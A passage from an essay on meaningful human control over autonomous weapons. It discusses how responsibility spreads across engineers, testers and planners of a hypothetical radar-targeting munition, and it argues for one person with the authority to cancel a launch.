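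Their mistakes may not be independent, though, because each may rely on the others to check for civilian radars. If each therefore misses the match 80% of the time, all three miss it about 51% of the time (0.8³), which is more often than one person checking carefully would.

Spreading control across many people can also leave none of them with enough to prevent the harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that everyone in the chain may be able to plead a limited role or the weapon's unpredictability. Something similar happened after the embassy bombing, when a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor said that the aircrew bore no responsibility for having the wrong target. The committee also thought that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Trabucco recognises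 this "many hands" problem and does not claim that the stages together add up to meaningful human control.

Ekelhof's example is also an easier case than the radar munition. Her planners knew which compound the pilot would bomb, so they could study it. The munition's planners know only a target profile and an area. Somebody has to compare the profile with what is in the area to discover that the weather radar matches it, but the engineer may never learn the area, and the planner may never see the profile's technical details.

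An army can reduce this problem by giving one person the job of making that comparison and the authority to cancel the launch. This would also do much to meet the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand the system and their responsibility for it. In the foreseeable version, that person would probably have saved the technician. In the unforeseeable version, they would have found nothing to compare. The engineer, the tester and the planner had all finished their work by 15:10, so only someone who was watching the munition and could still call it off had any chance of preventing the death.
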